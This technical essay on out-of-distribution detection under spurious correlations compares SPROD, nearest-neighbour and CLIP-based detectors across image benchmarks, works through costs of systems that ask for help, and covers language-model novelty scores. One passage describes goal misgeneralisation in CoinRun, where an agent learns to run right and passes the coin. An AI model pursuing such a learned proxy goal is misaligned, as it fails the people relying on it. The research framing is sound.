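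The nearest-neighbour score can provide the same benefit without identifying groups. A waterbird on land has other waterbirds on land nearby in feature space, so its distance to the $k$-th neighbour is small as long as $k$ is smaller than the group size.

Neither method helps if hundreds of irrelevant features outweigh the few that respond to the bird. The good results on Waterbirds therefore suggest that frozen features differ between scenes with and without a bird either in many directions or by a lot in a few.

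### Groups that SPROD can't find

SPROD can't split a class if the training set has no minority examples. At r = 1, the waterbird and landbird averages in the example are (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The lake is 1 away from the waterbird average, so a tight threshold still flags it. But that threshold also flags a new waterbird on land, which is 2 away from the landbird average and 4 from the waterbird average. A threshold loose enough to accept this bird would also accept the lake, and the detector would label the bird a landbird.

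SPROD also misses minority examples if its first stage classifies them correctly. At r = 0.6, the class averages are (1, 0.4) and (−1, −0.4). A waterbird on land is 2.4 from its own average and 2.56 from the other, so SPROD does not split the class. The threshold then has to be at least 2.4 to accept that waterbird, so the detector also accepts the lake, which is only 1.89 from the nearest average. At r = 0.9, it catches the lake. Real groups overlap, so the first stage would misclassify at least some minority images and the failure would be less abrupt than in this example.

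When the correlation disappears, at r = 0.5, one average per class is enough again, but only barely, because every bird in the example is 2 away from its class average and the lake is 2.24 away. Zohrabi and colleagues tested the stages separately on Waterbirds with frozen encoders and found that the first stage alone was competitive, especially at r = 0.5. At r = 0.9, all three versions did worse, but the full method's performance dropped the least. They didn't test correlation strengths in between.

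SPROD doesn't need many minority examples. Zohrabi and colleagues tested it with CLIP's image encoder, reducing the Waterbirds training set to a few images per minority group while keeping the correlation fixed. Performance quickly approached that of the full training set. With four images per minority group at r = 0.9, the training set has only 80 images, few enough to collect deliberately.

Using misclassification to find the groups also matters less than the example implies. Zohrabi and colleagues tried a version that instead divides each class by k-means, which clusters nearby points regardless of whether the first stage classified them correctly, using as many clusters as SPROD would have found. This version averaged 84.2% AUROC over five benchmarks, against 85.0% for SPROD. SPROD did better on CelebA (61.6% against 57.3%) but slightly worse on the two benchmarks with many classes. Most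 of SPROD's lead over other detectors therefore seems to come from the reference points themselves rather than how it finds the groups.

### Five benchmarks

Two of the five benchmarks, UrbanCars and Animals MetaCoCo, test situations that Waterbirds and CelebA don't cover.

UrbanCars consists of composite pictures in which the car, the background and the object beside the car can each be urban or country. Of the 3,996 country cars in the training set, 3,606 have both a country background and a country object, 380 have one of the two, and 10 have neither. The OOD images in the main results contain a background and an object but no car, and Zohrabi and colleagues found these harder to detect than images of the background alone. Each class has four groups, but SPROD can make at most two reference points per class, so some groups have to share a reference point.

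Animals MetaCoCo, mentioned earlier, contains 31,625 photographs of 26 kinds of animal. Zohrabi and colleagues selected them from the existing MetaCoCo collection and cleaned them by hand. The eight types of setting are at home, autumn, dim light, grass, in a cage, on snow, rock and water. The strength of the link between animal and setting varies widely. Of the dolphins, 77% are in water, but no setting accounts for more than 21% of the owls.

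All results in the next table come from a frozen ResNet-50 and are averages over five runs. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the FPR95.

| Benchmark | OOD inputs | SPROD | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | empty scenes | 98.8 / 4.7 | 98.6 / 4.8 |
| CelebA | bald men | 61.6 / 93.7 | 54.5 / 94.4 |
| UrbanCars | background and object, no car | 97.4 / 19.0 | 91.1 / 42.5 |
| Animals MetaCoCo | two held-out animals | 82.1 / 70.1 | 79.7 / 79.9 |
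| Spurious ImageNet | shortcut without the object | 85.3 / 58.0 | 77.4 / 70.4 |
| Average | | 85.0 / 49.1 | 80.3 / 58.4 |

Both detectors nearly solve Waterbirds, so the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing good detectors that use this encoder. SPROD's clearest practical advantage is on UrbanCars, where it misses fewer than half as many OOD images. The small groups could explain this. If the nearest-neighbour score uses a $k$ above 10, some of the neighbours of a country car with two urban cues must come from other groups. Zohrabi and colleagues note that the nearest-neighbour score is very sensitive to its settings, whereas SPROD has none to tune.

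The ten-point lead in FPR95 on the animals is harder to judge. The main results give standard deviations of 12 and 11 points for the two detectors, but the supplement gives 1.2 and 1.1 for the same averages. The other detectors' figures also differ by a factor of ten, so one set must be wrong. The lead is convincing only if the smaller figures are right.

On Spurious ImageNet, SPROD has the highest AUROC of the twelve detectors, but only by 0.1 points, and three others have a lower FPR95. SHE, which compares an input with stored patterns of ID features, has the lowest at 52.6%. Zohrabi and colleagues point out that most shortcuts in this dataset belong to a single class, as the bird feeder does to hummingbirds. A hummingbird without a feeder therefore doesn't look like another class, so misclassified images reveal little about the shortcut. Pretraining may also protect less here, because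 encoders commonly learn from ImageNet itself, including its photographs of hummingbirds at feeders.

On conventional OOD images, SPROD had an FPR95 of 0.0% on all five benchmarks, even CelebA, and the nearest-neighbour score never exceeded 0.6%.

SPROD also compares well with methods that require training. With a frozen ResNet-18, its AUROC on Waterbirds is 98.3%, while ASCOOD reached 97.5% by fine-tuning the same architecture on damaged copies of the training images. The difference means little because the two results come from different copies of Waterbirds, but SPROD did at least as well without training a network or using OOD examples to choose its settings.

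### Which pretrained encoder?

Zohrabi and colleagues repeated the experiments with nine other frozen encoders. The next table shows FPR95 for some of them. The first results column is for nearest neighbours and the others are for SPROD.

| Frozen encoder | Nearest neighbours, Waterbirds | SPROD, Waterbirds | SPROD, UrbanCars | SPROD, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 25.1 | 7.3 | 18.8 | 91.8 |
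| ResNet-50 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 19.0 | 93.7 |
| DINOv2-S | 1.6 | 1.3 | 24.4 | 94.7 |
| ViT-S | 39.7 | 9.1 | 25.0 | 95.0 |
| Swin-B | 43.5 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 92.3 |
| DeiT-B | 58.6 | 42.3 | 30.6 | 95.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 15.7 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 93.8 |

The nearest-neighbour score's near-perfect result on Waterbirds depends on the encoder. Its FPR95 is 1.6% with DINOv2-S, which learned from images without labels, and 58.6% with DeiT-B. SPROD is much less sensitive to the choice of encoder, but with DeiT-B it still accepts 42.3% of the empty scenes. The advice to use pretrained features is therefore incomplete, and someone without examples of empty scenes would have trouble telling which encoder will do badly.

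Better encoders also reduce SPROD's advantage on the animal photographs. With DINOv2-S, SPROD and nearest neighbours both have an AUROC of 91.2%. With ConvNeXt-B, SPROD has 92.0%, below the 94.7% of ViM, a score that combines features with logits. These encoders may have an unfair advantage, because ImageNet has classes for most of the 26 animals, and an encoder trained on it may already have been trained on animals held out from the detector's training set.

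### Why the CelebA result stands apart

On CelebA, SPROD accepts more than 90% of the bald men with every encoder, which is little better than chance.

Other papers report much better detection of bald men than SPROD's AUROC of 61.6%. Ming, Yin and Li got 82.0% with the energy score, and ASCOOD reached 86.5%. But Ming, Yin and Li fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to separate grey from non-grey hair, with r at about 0.8, while Zohrabi and colleagues used a frozen encoder for SPROD and separated blond from non-blond hair, with r at about 0.9. These two experiments have little in common besides the photographs. ASCOOD's result also comes from a fine-tuned network, with r at about 0.8.

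The class that the male cue suggests for a bald man depends on the hair colour being classified. In the blond task, the cue suggests "not blond", a varied class that includes black, brown and grey hair. A bald man fits easily into this class, and he isn't blond. In the grey task, the cue suggests the narrower class of grey-haired people, from which he may differ more visibly.

Freezing the encoder could also be a disadvantage here. ImageNet has no classes for hair colour, so pretraining does little to make an encoder represent hair in detail, while fine-tuning on hair colour trains it to do so directly. The result that fine-tuning hurts comes only from Waterbirds and may not hold for CelebA. Testing this would require comparing frozen and fine-tuned encoders on the same hair task with the same r.

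Comparisons within the same study are safer. In that study, SPROD scores 61.6%, while the Mahalanobis score, the best of the eleven existing detectors, reaches 57.8%. A shortage of training images doesn't seem to be the problem, since both SPROD and nearest neighbours did better on CelebA with a small part of the training set than with all of it. Zohrabi and colleagues don't explain this odd result.

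### Replacing reference images with words

An image-text model such as CLIP offers another source of reference points. It turns pictures and written descriptions into vectors in the same space, so the description of a class can take the place of an average over training images. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced a detector of this kind, MCM (maximum concept matching). It computes the cosine similarity $s_k(x)$ between the image and the description of each class $k$, and scores the image by

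$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the score.

With only two descriptions, the score has the same weakness as softmax confidence, because it depends only on the gap between the two similarities. Suppose the similarities divided by $\tau$ are 8 for "waterbird" and 5 for "landbird" on a photograph of a duck, and 3 and 0 on an empty lake. Both images get a score of 0.95, although neither description fits the lake well.

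*Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) compares images with neutral words, called agents, as well as with the class names. A simplified version adds the value for one neutral description to the denominator. If that value is 4 for both images, the duck's score falls only to 0.94, but the lake's falls to 0.27. The actual method, CMA, combines the similarities differently but also aims to lower the score of images that fit the neutral words about as well as the class names.

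MCM and CMA are the two detectors mentioned earlier that reach AUROCs above 98% on Waterbirds without training on its biased pictures. (Zohrabi and colleagues give CMA's AUROC as 98.6% in their text and 99.0% in their comparison table.) But MCM's 98.4% may not be easy to reproduce. Two later papers that reran it with the same type of CLIP encoder reported AUROCs of 90.3% and 93.3%, with FPR95s of 25.7% and 14.5%, compared with 5.9% in the original.

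Text may not be the important factor either. SPROD reached 99.0% AUROC and 2.9% FPR95 with CLIP's image encoder alone, even though its reference points came from the biased training images. Using an encoder that already represents birds well seems to matter more than avoiding those images.

Image-text models can also learn their own shortcuts, as the earlier results for CLIP on birds with swapped backgrounds and on Spurious ImageNet suggest. The captions are a plausible source, since many photographs with "duck" in the caption also show a pond. An engineer can calculate r for a dataset such as Waterbirds by counting the birds in each scene, but nobody knows in advance which correlations to count in the huge caption collections used to train these models.

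### Looking at parts

All of these detectors summarise the whole image as a single vector, in which a large stretch of water can outweigh a small bird. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose dividing the input into functional components instead. They argue that a single vector suppresses small local signs of novelty, while comparing image patches is unstable because patches mix the object with noise and spurious correlations.

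Liu and colleagues' detector, CoOD, requires no training and computes two scores. The first indicates whether any component looks unfamiliar, and the second whether the components fit together. The second score is for inputs whose parts are all familiar but whose combination is not. Neither whole-image nor patch-based methods detect these inputs well. Liu and colleagues report consistent improvements on both coarse and fine-grained OOD detection.

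The first score suits the boat on the lake because no bird has a hull. An empty lake is harder, since each of its parts also appears in the training images. The second score would detect it only if a missing bird counted as an inconsistency. If the scene also counted as a component, that score might flag a waterbird on land, which is an unusual combination of familiar parts.

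## What does this mean for a system that asks for help when an input looks unfamiliar?

Such a system acts alone when the familiarity score reaches the threshold and otherwise passes the input to a person or a stronger model. If its training data contain a shortcut, it may handle most spurious OOD inputs without asking for help and ask mostly about ordinary inputs.

Suppose the system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 200 are spurious OOD, and its FPR95 is 74.4%. Ming and colleagues got that result for the energy score when they trained on Waterbirds at r = 0.9.

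| | Handled alone | Passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 9,800 ID inputs | 9,310 | 490 |
| 200 spurious OOD inputs | 149 | 51 |

The system asks for help 541 times, and only 51 of those requests, about 9%, concern an OOD input. The detector still beats chance, since 541 inputs picked at random would include about 11 of the 200 OOD inputs.

A better detector would reduce the misses but not the needless requests, because the threshold fixes those at 5% of the ID inputs. Even if the detector caught all 200, the system would make 690 requests, and only 29% of them would be necessary.

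The person who answers the requests sees 51 OOD inputs among 541 but can't tell whether the system missed another 10 or 149. To find out, someone has to inspect inputs that the system handled alone. About 1.6% of those are OOD, so a random sample of 500 would contain about eight.

In the 9% figure, only OOD inputs count as good reasons to ask for help. Ming and colleagues' classifier also mislabelled about 5% of the birds in that experiment, and asking for help with those is useful too.

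### Moving the threshold

An FPR95 describes only one threshold, but we can estimate what happens at others by assuming that ID and OOD scores follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread. Under that assumption, an FPR95 of 74.4% means the two averages are about one standard deviation apart.

| ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs handled alone | Needless requests | Share of requests that are warranted |
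|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 182 | 98 | 16% |
| 95% | 149 | 490 | 9% |
| 90% | 123 | 980 | 7% |
| 80% | 88 | 1,960 | 5% |
| 50% | 32 | 4,900 | 3% |

Raising the threshold always catches more OOD inputs, but each step adds more needless requests per extra input caught. Going from 99% to 95% adds about 12 needless requests for every extra OOD input caught, going from 95% to 90% adds about 19, and going from 90% to 80% adds about 28. Moving from 95% to 90% is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is worse than about 19 needless requests. To catch 95% of the OOD inputs, the system would have to request help on nearly three quarters of the ID inputs.

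The right threshold also depends on how common OOD inputs are, which the engineer may not know. If 2,000 of the 10,000 inputs were spurious OOD, 56% of the requests would be warranted at the original threshold. But the system would also handle 1,488 OOD inputs without asking for help, so a high share of warranted requests doesn't mean that the system misses few OOD inputs.

### Which birds trigger the needless requests?

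Minority birds would trigger more than their share of requests for help, because conflicting cues lower their scores. In the earlier Gaussian example, the scene shifts the log-odds by 8 in either direction, and the bird shifts them by 4.5. If a tenth of the birds are on the unusual scene, a threshold that accepts 95% of all birds flags about 31% of the minority birds and 2% of the others. The 980 minority birds would then account for about 300 of the 490 requests.

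Some of these requests are useful. In the example, the classifier would mislabel about 175 of those 300 birds, and a person could correct the labels. But if the system refused flagged inputs instead of passing them to a person, it would refuse minority birds about 14 times as often as the others.

The example exaggerates the shortcut's strength in Waterbirds, so the exact shares mean little, but Sahoo and colleagues' results on vision-language models point in the same direction. The system doesn't ask for help with minority birds that it confidently mislabels.

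### A coin in the wrong place

A classifier can ask about an image at any time before it answers, but an agent that acts step by step has to ask early enough for the help to be useful. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player has to reach a coin.

During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. The agent learned to run right, which worked as well as looking for the coin. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place, and the agent often jumped over it and kept going. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means the agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards.

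Trinh and colleagues let this agent ask for help from a mentor, a second agent trained on levels where the coin had been moved. Each request replaced one of the agent's actions with the mentor's. They set the thresholds for asking from scores in the training levels and compared triggers at equal request rates over 1,000 test levels.

Five of the triggers measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action, using the probability or logit of the best or chosen action, or the entropy of all the action probabilities. Two others used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that trains a network to map familiar observations close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. One took the raw screen as input, and the other took the agent's internal features.

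All seven triggers helped the agent reach the coin more often than it did alone. But asking for help at random moments worked clearly better than the five triggers based on actions, and about as well as Deep SVDD.

Timing explains much of this. Action-based requests came mostly at the far right wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin was in view. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so the mentor could steer the agent while the coin was still ahead. Deep SVDD on the internal features also triggered requests throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between those requests and the coin's appearance.

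They then trained two more policies on the test levels when to ask for help. Such training isn't possible in ordinary use, but it shows how much room for improvement there is. Both policies did much better than every other trigger. The policy given the raw screen asked in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never without it. The policy given the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges.

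Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all. If so, no novelty score computed from those features could detect it. The evidence is indirect, because the coin was often on a ledge and the agent may have done well enough by asking for help near ledges. Training a classifier to predict from the features whether a coin is on the screen would test the claim directly.

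A level with a moved coin is not a spurious OOD input, because it still contains the true goal and the agent could have succeeded without help. Its closest equivalent in Waterbirds is a waterbird on land. A level with no coin would be closer to the empty lake.

The far right wall is a partial exception. The action-based triggers did activate when the agent passed the coin and reached the wall, where it would usually find the coin but now didn't. But in training the level ended when the agent reached that spot, so being there with the game still running was itself unfamiliar, whereas an image of an empty lake has no comparable sign of unfamiliarity for a classifier to detect.

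### Nineteen more environments

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, ran a broader comparison that puts a price on help. Their agent chooses at every step whether it or the expert acts. When the expert acts, the reward is

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \bar{R},$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the game's own reward, $\bar{R}$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the price. At $\alpha = 1$, leaving everything to the expert earns about zero on average. They scored each method over a range of prices, because the right price depends on who is answering.

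The 19 environments are three grid mazes, eleven video games and five robot tasks such as stacking blocks. The agent's trigger for asking for help had to be chosen without access to the expert or the test conditions. Danesh and colleagues therefore set thresholds by simulating the situation in the training environment, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert.

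No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking for help at random with a tuned probability was again among the strongest. Triggers based on the logits, including softmax confidence and energy, significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. Deep SVDD had done better than the action-based triggers in the moved-coin test, so neither result is enough to decide which kind of trigger to use.

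(The paper's main text has the agent hand over control when Deep SVDD finds an observation unfamiliar, but its appendix describes handing over when the anomaly score is below the threshold. If the code followed the appendix, the comparison would be unfair to Deep SVDD.)

When Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds using the real test conditions, performance barely changed in most environments. Replacing the single-score rule with a policy trained on the test environment substantially improved performance in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that a threshold on one score is too simple a rule for deciding when to ask for help.

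These tests are even less like the empty lake. The changes include larger mazes, harder game levels, and blocks in new shapes and colours, and the task can still be done. The CoinRun test made the levels harder instead of moving the coin. The paper reports little about when the requests for help came, so we can't tell from it whether the late requests in the moved-coin test are typical.

### New requests in familiar language

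A bank's chatbot faces a similar problem when a customer asks, in ordinary banking language, for something the service doesn't cover. Three experiments from 2026 test novelty scores computed from language models' internal representations in roughly this situation. None involved a planted shortcut, so they don't establish that the image results apply to language models.

The closest match is an experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*. They sorted banking questions by what the customer wants, and treated 38 kinds of request as known and 39 as unknown. They also had a language model reword 500 of the known requests without changing their meaning. They computed novelty scores from the features at one layer of a frozen language model, and set the threshold using only known requests.

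| Score | New kinds of request flagged | Reworded known requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 18% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours | 9% | 73% |
| Linear classifier trained with out-of-scope examples | 4% | 13% |

In a control test on film-review sentences of the familiar kind, each score flagged 5 or 6%. The nearest-neighbour score flagged the new requests only slightly more often than that, and the linear classifier no more often. The Mahalanobis score flagged more of them but still let 82% through, and it flagged every reworded request that the service could have answered. A language model did the rewording, so the score may have reacted more to machine-written style than to the rewording itself.

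(The paper's main comparison gives a linear classifier of the same design an AUROC of 95.8% on banking questions, against 45% here. The classifier may have learned from different out-of-scope examples in the two cases, which would make it a poor guide to requests nobody anticipated.)

The rewording also exposes a weakness in the cost calculation. Li, Wang and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration, which guarantees that a new known request triggers a false alarm with a probability of at most

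$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chosen rate and $M$ the number of known requests used for calibration. With $\varepsilon$ = 5% and $M$ = 1,000, the limit is 5.1%. But the guarantee requires new requests to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. The reworded ones didn't, and the false alarm rate was 100%. The 490 needless requests out of 9,800 depend on the same condition.

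Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, used a sparse autoencoder to break a language model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They kept each text's ten strongest features at every layer and counted how often one feature followed another from layer to layer in familiar texts. They treated a new text as unfamiliar if its transitions were rare in the familiar texts.

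The AUROC was between 88% and 98% with Gemma-2 2B, a small language model, when one of four news topics was the known class. It fell to 74% on a collection with 150 known kinds of request, many of them close in meaning. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the features are too coarse to separate requests with similar meanings.

Shaheen and Mendelson also looked at the misses. When business news was the known class, the technology articles that scored as most familiar were largely about earnings, such as a report of higher profits at Intel. They regard these as real overlap between the topics, and an article on Intel's profits is business news. In text, it can be hard to say where the familiar context ends and the content begins, whereas a photo of a lake without a bird plainly doesn't show a waterbird.

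A novelty detector's ranking can be worse than random. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, fitted a Mahalanobis distance to ordinary tweets, using nine features that describe how a small language model's representation changes across its layers. Among tweets in similar length ranges, the distance had an AUROC of 44.4% for detecting hateful ones, so it ranked them as more familiar than ordinary tweets more often than not. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 64.4% with the same features, so the features did contain information that helps distinguish the two groups.

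The reversal comes from how the two groups spread out. A group's average squared distance is the squared distance of its centre plus the spread around that centre. The hateful tweets' centre was farther away, which added 0.38, but they were more tightly clustered, which subtracted 2.08. When Saghir artificially gave both groups the same spread, the AUROC rose to 54.5%. This isn't a general fix, because the same change made spam harder to detect, lowering its AUROC from 74.2% to 63.6%.

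Another score's AUROC for separating spam from ordinary messages fell from 91.9% to 53.0% when Saghir compared messages in the same length ranges. The score had apparently depended mostly on length, so a system using it would be unlikely to ask for help with spam of ordinary length.

Saghir found the backward ranking again with ironic tweets, at 43.5%, and with toxic comments from another source, at 46.7%. In ten further comparisons, the distance score was better than chance in five, and the other five were inconclusive. All the models had at most four billion parameters, so it's unclear whether larger ones would show the same backward ranking.
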